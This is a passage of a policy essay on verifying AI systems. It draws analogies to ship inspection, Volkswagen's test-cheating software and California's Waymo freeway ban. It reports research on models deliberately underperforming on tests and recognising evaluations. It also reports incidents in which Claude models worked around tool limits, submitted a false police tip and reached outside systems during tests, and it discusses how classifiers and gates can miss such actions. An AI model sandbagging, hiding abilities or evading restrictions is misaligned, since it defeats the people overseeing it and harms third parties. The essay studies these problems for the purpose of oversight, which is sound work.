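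A model that suspects it is being tested could try harder, as students usually do in exams, so suspicion doesn't necessarily lead to underperformance. But it does weaken any conclusion that rests on good behaviour, and UK AISI has attached a caveat about growing evaluation awareness to its own tests for sabotage.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, demonstrated it in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models a multiplication test and documents describing the consequences of the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the answers right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they said that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skill.

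The experiment was contrived, since the researchers put the incentive where the model would read it, but it showed that a 2024 model could selectively lower its score without being trained to. It is much less clear how often this happens in real evaluations.

A dishonest developer could also train a system to underperform on tests. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. The models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge but kept most of their general ability, so an inspector who looked only at the overall scores would have noticed nothing odd.

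METR checked for sandbagging when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a score too high. OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in both the scores and the review. This approach was sensible, but it made METR's measurement depend partly on what OpenAI declared.

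### How road tests caught Volkswagen

Regulators have already dealt with a machine that recognised a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. During the test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software inferred from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure that a test was under way. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

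Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while measuring diesel cars' emissions in ordinary driving for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They were not looking for cheating. They fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, drove them around Californian cities, and took the Passat to Seattle and back. On the main test routes, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The BMW generally met it on the road too, so the instruments or the traffic were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

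The road test showed a gap between two readings but not its cause. Volkswagen offered technical excuses and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted to the software in September 2015, about 16 months after the university's report, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

Since 2017 the European Union has required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Road results vary with hills, weather and driving style, so the rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators accepted a less precise measurement because it was harder to cheat, and AI regulators may have to do the same.

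The comparison with AI is close when a developer trains a model to hide an ability. It is looser when a model has learned to tell tests from real use during training without anyone intending it, because there may be no guilty engineer to question and the developer could be as unaware as the regulator.

### Finding a hidden ability

The nearest equivalent of the road test is to watch a model do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks.

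In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculated that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI had found in its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on Naam's own conversion between two different measures. Still, tests have tended to overstate how able models are at real work, whereas Volkswagen's laboratory tests understated how much its cars polluted on the road.

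That is mildly reassuring about ordinary skills but offers little reassurance about dangerous ones. A car pollutes on every journey, so anyone who follows it with an instrument will detect the pollution. A model's ability to help with a bioweapon stays hidden until somebody asks for that help, and the regulator can't wait for a real attempt. Testing in real use can catch common, visible behaviour, but a tester looking for rare and terrible abilities has to stage the request, which brings back the problem that the model may recognise the test.

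Stronger elicitation is more useful when a model may be underperforming on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities behind a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore full performance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on as little as one correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too.

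That last result is a nuisance for someone trying to detect cheating, but it hardly matters to a regulator enforcing a limit. A regulator who has found a model's highest score doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging, just as the Mississippi pilots needed only the ship's true draft. But nobody can be sure of having found the highest score. Researchers who hid the abilities themselves knew what full performance looked like, while an inspector facing a new model does not.

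The remaining option is to examine a model's internals, the patterns of numerical activity as it works. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, misbehaviour rose somewhat. This suggests that recognising the test had been improving the model's results, and the researchers could use the change to estimate by how much.

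Such methods could warn an inspector that a model is treating a task as a test, and might one day reveal an ability that it isn't using. At present they are better at raising suspicion than at producing a number. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, they looked promising but also raised false alarms. They require access to the weights, and an inspector would have to interpret patterns whose meaning researchers only partly understand, whereas a draft scale needs very little interpretation.

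### Removing an ability before release

If an ability is hard to measure, a developer might prefer to reduce it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights, which it could never recall.

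Moonshot had a good comparison because it had also trained a version without the cuts. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts reversed about a sixth of the improvement since then. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so attackers could already get a model slightly better at this than the released version.

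The cuts made a real but small reduction in hacking ability, perhaps because hacking uses so many of the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find a flaw to repair it has most of the skills needed to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be an excellent programmer. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

More specialised knowledge may be easier to leave out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of text, and their other abilities didn't suffer. But they could still use the missing information when the prompt included it, so a model that can search the web might recover much of what its developer removed.

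Blocking the use of an ability is different from removing it. NIST, the US standards agency, published a test of the earlier Kimi K3's hacking ability, in which the model scored 32% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. TechInformed reported that the evaluators compared it with closed American models that had their safeguards switched off. That was the right choice for measuring ability, but the public versions have their safeguards on, so the scores don't describe what an ordinary customer could get those models to do.

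### How long a reading lasts

A draft reading at Panama has to stay accurate for about a day, but a company may use an AI model for years, and the model's capabilities may grow even if nobody changes its weights. The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score are an example. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed improvements that developers and users can add after the main training, such as access to tools, better prompts and extra training on particular tasks. Most raised test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a 20-fold increase would have. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

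Updates can also change results while a product's name stays the same. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always that it wasn't, so neither was really checking. The update had changed the model's usual answer, which looked like a change in ability because the test used only primes.

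Even a careful outside evaluation can be out of date by the time it is published. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, based on September 23 observations of an early snapshot of the model. In those 47 days, METR completed a broader study with far more internal information from Anthropic, and it referred readers to that study instead.

A regulator could estimate how long a reading will last. For a service whose developer keeps replacing the model with a better one, the calculation is:

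days until the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ reading)

Suppose the limit is a time horizon of 40 hours and the current model is measured at 27. At METR's doubling time of about 110 days, the service would reach the limit in roughly 62 days. But if the measurement is too low by a factor of two, which is METR's usual error, the true horizon is 54 hours and the service is already over the limit. People would notice a similar error in a ship's draft, because the ship would be drawing 28 metres instead of 14.

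To keep test results current, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to allow for better tools and further training. An outside inspector could also tie each result to a specific file of weights, a list of tools and an expiry date. If a hospital had cleared a model to summarise letters and its supplier then added web browsing, the old result would no longer apply, even though the hash of the weights file was unchanged. The inspector would usually have to rely on the supplier or the hospital to report the new tool.

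## Limits on what a deployed system may do

The main attraction of action limits is that they work the same way however capable the model is, and whether or not it can detect a test. For example, if a hospital worries that its supplier has added web browsing to a model that summarises letters, it can block the model's computers from reaching the web, which is simpler than testing the model again.

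Other industries already depend on limits like this. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mention automatic flight systems that crews may use only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, hospital pumps with set ranges for dose and flow, and factory robots that work inside cages. Manheim and Homewood call measures that prevent failures "control" and distinguish them from "oversight", which mostly detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to do better next time. Control requires someone to watch the system in real time or to define beforehand what it may do. For AI agents, defining what the system may do is usually the hard part.

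### Kinds of action limit

The factory's purchasing agent could be subject to all the common kinds of limit at once. For example, the factory might now let a manager approve orders above $500 and add a daily cap.

| Kind of limit | Example | What the enforcer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | The agent may read stock records and place orders, but not change suppliers' bank details | The tool requested, with a list |
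| Spending cap | Orders above $500 need approval, and the agent may spend $2,000 a day | The price and the day's total, with two numbers |
| Rate cap | At most 30 orders a week | A count, with a number |
| Allowed network destinations | Only the ordering pages of 12 approved suppliers | The web address, with a list |
| Permitted places and times | Orders only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., for delivery to the factory | The clock and the delivery address, with the rule |

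Spending caps fit the first premise best, because the cap and the loss are both in dollars. A list of permitted tools is cruder, because it doesn't separate harmful uses of a tool from harmless ones. For example, an agent with access to email could use it to ask about a late delivery or to send the payroll to a stranger.

Rate caps mostly delay a successful attack. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a cap of ten attempts a day limits the chance of a break-in on the first day to about 40%. After ten days of attempts, a break-in is almost certain, so the cap is of little use unless somebody notices the failures early.

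### Instructions and gates

An operator can write a limit into the instructions that a model receives before it starts work, or enforce it with something outside the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls the written kind "Pretty Please" prompts. They help a model choose sensible plans, but nothing guarantees that it will follow the prompts, so the paper recommends a hard mechanism wherever someone can define the rule precisely enough.

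*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested two ways of restricting three models to authorised tools. The first was to give them an explicit list of those tools, which they did not reliably keep to. The second was to put a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the models and their tools. The proxy hid the forbidden tools and checked each call again before running it, which reduced unauthorised calls to exactly 0%.

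That zero comes from the design, so it should hold for other models too. It depends on the assumptions that nobody has tampered with the register of tools and that the system issuing the agents' credentials is trustworthy. Other researchers are working on the same idea. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into gates that software can verify before an agent runs, and *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) puts enforcement at a trusted boundary between an agent and its tools.

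A gate outside the model may still belong to the operator, who can switch it off without telling anyone. To find out whether the gate is working, an outsider has to trust the operator or ask to test it. The fourth premise, that outsiders can measure without trusting the operator, is much more likely to hold when a separate institution, such as the factory's bank, runs the gate.

### One order, step by step

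Suppose the agent finds that the factory is low on bearings and decides to buy $450 worth.

1. The agent sends the payment service a request that names the supplier, the goods, the price and the account to charge.
2. The service compares the request with the limits on file. The supplier is on the list, $450 is below $500, and the day's total would stay within $2,000.
3. The service pays. It would have held a $600 order for the manager and refused an order from an unknown supplier. The agent receives the answer but can't edit the limits.
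4. The service records the request, the result, the time and the version of the limits it applied. It records refusals as well as payments, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of trouble.

The fifth premise, that a reading stays true until the next check, holds better for action limits than for the canal. Lock staff measure a ship's draft and then rely on that figure for the rest of the crossing. The payment service checks every order, so its reading only has to stay true between the comparison and the payment. Someone at the factory could still raise the limit from $500 to $5,000, so the record needs to include the limit's version.

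The factory, the payment service and the supplier each have their own record of a completed order, and an auditor can compare the three. If only the operator has a record, it is closer to the draft that a ship's crew types into the radio system. The operator can make such a record harder to rewrite by linking each entry to the one before:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

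H is the function that calculates the hash. An auditor who noted the last hash on Monday can tell on Friday whether anyone has altered Monday's entries. The chain doesn't record actions that never went through the gate, so the auditor still needs the bank's or supplier's records to look for them.

Payment companies and AI developers have published standards that work similarly. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a buyer digitally signs a "mandate" that states what an agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. The seller and the payment company can both verify the signature, and the signed mandates remain as evidence of who authorised what. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the same month, uses a payment token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. In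 both systems, a company other than the agent's operator can refuse the payment.

These standards cover only purchases. The nearest equivalent for other actions is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, which the proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* used. The protocol's 2025 versions describe how a service can give an agent access to only some functions, but they make authorisation optional.

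### Four orders for $450

Now suppose the agent wants $1,800 worth of pump parts from one supplier, and places four orders on the same afternoon.

| Order | Price | $500 or less? | Total for the day | $2,000 or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | Yes | $450 | Yes |
| 2 | $450 | Yes | $900 | Yes |
| 3 | $450 | Yes | $1,350 | Yes |
| 4 | $450 | Yes | $1,800 | Yes |

Every check passes, and the factory has spent more than three times the approval threshold without a manager seeing any of it. The agent may have split the purchase because small orders go through faster, or because the supplier's website listed the parts separately. The payment service can't tell which, and it doesn't need to if it adds a rule about totals:

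hold the order if (spending with this supplier in the last 24 hours + new order) > $500

The first order goes through. The second would bring the total to $900, so the service holds it and the manager sees what is happening. The most the agent can spend with one supplier in any 24 hours without approval falls from $2,000 to $500.

The rule delays some ordinary orders. Suppose the agent places 100 orders a month, and 12 of them break the new rule for innocent reasons, such as two workshops needing supplies from the same wholesaler. If each takes five minutes to review, the manager spends an hour a month on reviews. If the manager takes three hours to get to each one, those 12 orders also go out three hours late. That hardly matters for a box of gloves but could be expensive for a part needed to restart a stopped machine.

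Other rules would catch the same four orders, at different costs:

| Added rule | What it would still miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per supplier in 24 hours | Orders spread over four days or four suppliers | Some repeat orders wait |
| $500 per supplier in 7 days | Orders spread over four suppliers | Many more repeat orders wait |
| $500 a day across all suppliers | Orders spread over four days | Most busy days need a manager |
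| $500 per project, with a project named on each order | Orders that name the wrong project | Staff have to define projects and check the names |

The project rule comes closest to what the factory cares about, but it relies on the agent to name the project. This is another declared state, so the factory would have to check a sample of the agent's declarations. The 24-hour rule for each supplier is probably the best place to start, because the payment service already has all the information needed to apply it.

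For decades, banks have dealt with people who split transactions. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must add together several made on the same day if they know one person is behind them. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime, but prosecutors have to prove that motive. The bank can add up the transactions without knowing why they were split.

Limits can cover actions taken together as well as single actions, which weakens the objection that permitted actions, like the four orders, will always be able to add up to harm. Five agents with a daily cap of $2,000 each can spend $10,000 in a day, but the factory can prevent that by putting the cap on their shared account. Combinations of different actions are harder to limit. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 about agents that can access private data, read material from strangers and send messages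 out. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger hide instructions in a web page and receive the private data by email. A gate can withhold one of the three, for instance by blocking outgoing messages once an agent has opened confidential files.

Rules like these work only against combinations somebody has thought of. Manheim and Homewood list gaps in the specification among the ways that technical control can fail, and careful enforcement can't repair them. The critic is therefore right that action limits can't rule out harm in general. They can limit particular losses, though the factory's weekly loss from bad orders is easier to limit than the harm an agent might do with a customer list.

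### California keeps driverless cars off freeways

In November 2026, California imposed an action limit on the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. They are among the best-known AI systems in public use. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved the areas where they could operate, and a map published by the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, shows the Northern California area after the DMV enlarged it in November 2025. The industry calls the limits within which such a system may operate its operational design domain.

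On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. As Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV changed the company's permit on November 11 to bar driverless operation on freeways. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

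The state had already tried a narrower remedy. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said that earlier restrictions and corrective actions had followed similar incidents on May 18. When cars kept entering construction zones, the DMV called driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

The new limit is much broader than the danger, because most miles of freeway have no construction on them. It prevents a great deal of driving that would probably have been safe. But California replaced a boundary that moved from night to night, and that the cars had trouble recognising, with one that is fixed and easy to recognise. The harmless freeway miles lost are a sort of margin.

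Outsiders can observe compliance fairly well, because Waymo's cars are easy to recognise and share the road with police, construction crews and people with phones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, noted that a driver had filmed the encounter with the highway patrol. The DMV could also ask for the cars' location records and compare them with sightings. If a company falsified those records, footage from any camera on the route could contradict them.

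Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so a witness has to see whether the driver's seat is empty to recognize a violation. The DMV also didn't announce the restriction until November 17, so a member of the public who saw a Waymo with no one in the driver's seat on the freeway in the six days before that would have had no reason to report it.

The bar took effect without the three weeks' notice that Panama tries to give. That seems fair, since a taxi can leave a freeway at the next exit. Under California's newer rules, driverless cars must respond even faster. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can electronically order a company to keep its fleet out of an area or remove it within two minutes. Officials at the scene can then see whether the cars have gone.

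California could impose the ban without measuring how well the cars drive, but it has to measure that before lifting the ban. Potter reported that the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Proving this requires capability tests, with the difficulties they bring.

The restriction may also make passengers less safe if they switch to ordinary taxis for freeway journeys, since Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But that figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so it is weak evidence about construction zones at freeway speed, where the people at risk include workers who never chose to ride in a Waymo. The company also went further than the order required. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported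 that it stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had used them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Few people can notice when a software agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data restricted by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and most were forms of "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

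On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

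A gate that enforced exactly that list of forbidden actions would also have let the tip through, because the list had a gap. A list of permitted actions would have been more likely to close it. If the model had been allowed only to read pages, software could have blocked the form. That stricter rule would also have blocked many harmless tasks, because a website's search box is often a form.

Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, though it was in the website's records, marked as spam. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so nothing in the record pointed to an AI system. Records held by outsiders are much more useful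 if agents have to identify themselves.

The company had reported more serious incidents earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the open internet. A tester could have found the mistake beforehand by trying to reach an outside address, much as an inspector can send the factory's payment service a $501 order.

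Even a complete record takes a lot of reading. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. Preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, helped it discover that it had missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe.

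In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. If the test setup had allowed connections only to the simulation, the model's understanding of its task would have mattered much less.

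Anthropic responded to its October findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective control that Anthropic had also built. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

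The suspension is closer to a draft limit than the classifier is. A computer either can or can't reach the internet, and an outsider could test that in a minute. A classifier sorts actions by what they look like, so it will miss some bad actions and stop some good ones. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's new tooling blocked all the cases described in October in the company's own tests. That is a good start, but the company already knew about those cases.

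### When text is the harm, and when limits cost too much

Limits on actions can miss harm done through text. A spending cap would not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, which was only a few sentences long, and text alone can defraud a pensioner or explain how to make a poison. For agents, a gate can partly address this by restricting the tools that text usually has to pass through to reach anyone. The factory can let its agent write only to approved suppliers, which would keep it from sending tips to the police or emails to pensioners.

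Limiting a system's actions doesn't remove the need to limit its capabilities when the danger is knowledge. If a user asks a chatbot about poison, the chatbot's only action is to answer, and a gate that blocked every answer would make the chatbot useless. Companies use filters to block dangerous answers, but a filter has to judge what an answer means, and an outsider can't verify that judgment with a single measurement. A regulator therefore still has to consider what the model can explain and who may use it.

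Tight limits can also make an agent pointless. If the purchasing agent had to ask about every order, the manager might as well do the buying. Frequent requests also wear people down. Manheim and Homewood warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts stop paying attention, and of human approval that is only a formality in an automated process. If a manager approves 99 out of 100 held orders within seconds, the cap may be too low, or the manager may have stopped reading. The factory could find out by including a few orders that the manager ought to refuse, just as airport software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

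An operator can estimate how much legitimate work a limit would hold up before imposing it. The payment service could run a proposed rule for a month without enforcing it and record which orders it would have held. If it would have held 12 orders and the manager would have approved them all, the factory can decide whether the protection is worth holding up that many good orders. This estimate is easier to make for a purchasing agent with 12 suppliers than for a research agent that may need any page on the web. A short list of allowed destinations would make the research agent nearly useless, so its operator has to accept a looser limit or, as Anthropic did for its evaluations, go without the live web.

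## Who checks, and who can refuse

A limit on an AI system achieves little if the company that runs the system can waive it. The sixth premise of the comparison with ships is that every system must pass an inspection by someone who can refuse it. Whether the inspection works depends on who appoints and pays the inspectors, and on how much they must prove before refusing a system. Ports settled these questions for ships long ago, mostly against the shipowner.

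### Pilots and lock staff

At Panama, the people who read a ship's draft, direct the ship and turn it away all work for the canal. Under its navigation regulation, the Panama Canal Authority, not the shipowner, chooses the pilots and decides how many each ship needs. The toll covers the usual number, and the shipowner pays extra for any more. The Authority's *Transit Operations* (2018) places the pilots and the lock staff in the same division, which also enforces the navigation rules.

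The canal's inspectors aren't disinterested, since the canal depends on tolls and earns nothing extra by being strict. But it has a much larger interest in keeping the channel open, because one ship stuck in the wrong place could hold up all the others. That is a good reason to trust the canal's inspections even though it takes money from the ships it inspects. The same reason doesn't apply to an AI evaluator, which has no comparable asset of its own to protect.

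Florida licenses its pilots instead of employing them, and it carefully regulates their incentives. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) describe piloting as too important to leave to market forces. A board restricts the number of licences and a committee sets the fees, so a pilot can't win customers by charging less. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1957* (1993), a bill with an early version of these rules, proposed that a five-member panel set the fees, with one pilot, one member from the shipping side and three people with no financial interest in either piloting or shipping. The bill also forbade pilots to favour particular customers.

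Florida also restricts refusals. A pilot may turn down a ship only for a justifiable safety concern or, if the ship is leaving port, because its owner hasn't paid. The Mississippi pilots who sent an overloaded ship back from Southwest Pass had such a safety concern. The rule keeps pilots from using their position to extract favours, and designers of AI checks should worry about the same abuse.

The master keeps some responsibility after the pilot comes aboard. At Panama the crew must carry out the pilot's orders correctly and promptly, and the master or a qualified officer must be on the bridge. If the owner wants compensation from the canal after an accident, the canal authority's own Board of Inspectors must investigate first (Panama Canal Authority, 2026).

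The canal authority therefore makes the rule, applies it and holds the first inquiry when something goes wrong. Giving one body that much power is tolerable when the disputed fact is a ship's draft, which a second person can read. It would be harder to accept in an AI regulator whose test results only a few experts can interpret.

### Refusing a ship

The Panama Canal Authority publishes its grounds for refusing ships. It can deny passage to a ship that sits too deep, leans by ten degrees or more, is too long or too wide, or gives the pilot a dangerously poor view. It can also refuse a ship whose cargo, hull or machinery might damage the locks or block the channel. Some of these grounds call for judgment, but checking the draft limit takes only a reading. A ship that is too deep has to turn back or wait.

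The owner can't claim compensation for a delay caused by breaking the canal's rules. If officials risked a lawsuit over every lost day, they would be slower to refuse a ship.

The canal can also let through a ship that fails a requirement if it decides the ship could cross safely with extra help from the canal, and it can charge the owner for that help. An AI regulator could do something similar with a developer whose safeguards fall short. For example, it could allow the developer to sell only to vetted customers and make the developer pay for outside monitors to watch how those customers use the model.

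### Who pays for an accident

A shipowner has selfish reasons to respect a draft limit. A ship that hits the bottom may need repairs, and it earns nothing in dry dock. If the ship has damaged the canal's property, the Panama Canal Authority can also keep it from leaving until security for payment is provided.

The harm from an AI model often falls on people who never dealt with its developer. If a thief uses a model to break into a dental practice, the practice and its patients bear most of the cost. The part that matters to the developer's accounts is:

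expected cost to developer = chance of harm × size of harm × share the developer pays

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million. If three more months of testing would remove the danger and cost the developer $40 million in lost sales, society would be much better off with the delay. But a developer that expects to pay for only 5% of the damage has an expected cost of $5 million, so it makes more money by releasing the model now.

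The developer may bear only a small share of the loss because victims can't tell which model the attacker used, because a court blames the user, or because the damage is more than the company is worth. The developer's reputation and its staff's consciences are also reasons for care, but they are less dependable than a shipowner's risk of losing the ship, so AI needs an outside check more than shipping does.

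### Evaluators inside the laboratory

At present, developers largely control who checks them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which outside evaluators typically examine a leading model only if its developer invites or hires them. Some developers have withheld details about their models or given evaluators very short deadlines. An evaluator who objects has little leverage, since the developer can ask someone else next time.

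In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their laboratories, with "employee-like" privileges and a chance to examine models before release. Anthropic then partnered with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation business.

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, much as a pilot works aboard a ship, and can notice things that would never appear in a system card. But the evaluator is there with the developer's permission, whereas a pilot is sent by the port. A pilot at Panama also controls the ship's movement, while access to a model doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop its release. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already cast doubt on the independence of these evaluations.

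They also worry that evaluators and laboratory staff know each other too well. Few people are qualified, and many of them share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter. Having them work in the same building is unlikely to help. Still, an evaluator who sees the model before release, even one who can't block it, is much better than one who first sees it when the public does.

### What an independent verifier would need

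An independent verification organization is a licensed outside body that assesses whether an AI system meets set requirements. In the version Kalkar and colleagues propose, lawmakers decide which systems need a check, the verifier checks those systems against the standard, and a regulator or court acts on the result. The canal divides the work similarly among those who set the draft limit, those who read the draft marks on the hull, and those who decide what happens to the ship.

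The verifier would first write down what it wants to find out, which version of the system it will test and how, and what evidence it needs. A separate oversight body would decide whether the requests were proportionate. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two sides couldn't agree.

If the evidence still didn't arrive, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to count as a valid result, so that a company can't gain by withholding evidence. This will only work if the regulator treats such a result as a reason to refuse, because a developer that can sell an unexamined model anyway has an incentive to withhold evidence.

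Companies that use someone else's model may not have the evidence a verifier needs. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for the data, the agency failed to supply it in a credible, complete and timely form. A hospital that buys a model could easily end up in the same position, so Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to give information directly to a verifier examining a customer's system.

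They propose publishing the results in layers. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, customers would receive the parts that concern their use, and the public would get a short statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limitations. This protects trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on the oversight body's word, whereas anyone with a boat can repeat a ship's draft reading.

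They suggest that companies fund verification by paying compulsory fees, on a sliding scale, into a common pool. An administrator independent of the companies would choose the verifier, assign the work and pay for it. Panama's tolls work in much the same way, since ship operators pay for a pilot but can't choose which one. Part of the pool would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto.

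A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trust keeps Meta from paying board members directly, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish it.

Verifiers also need checking. Kalkar and colleagues recommend including simulated cases in verifiers' ordinary work, so that verifiers don't know when someone is assessing them. Verifiers, like AI models, may behave better during a test.

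### What the new American laws require

Several American states passed laws on outside verification in 2026, and Congress is considering another. Kalkar and colleagues summarise them as follows:

| Law | Who must have an outside check | What the check covers | Who approves the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Nobody | Mainly the safety and risks of models | The state's Government Operations Agency |
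| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Catastrophic risks | No named body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Nobody, though companies can volunteer | AI systems, against standards set by the state | The state's consumer protection department, which can approve up to five |
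| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Whether developers are reducing catastrophic risks | The US Department of Commerce |

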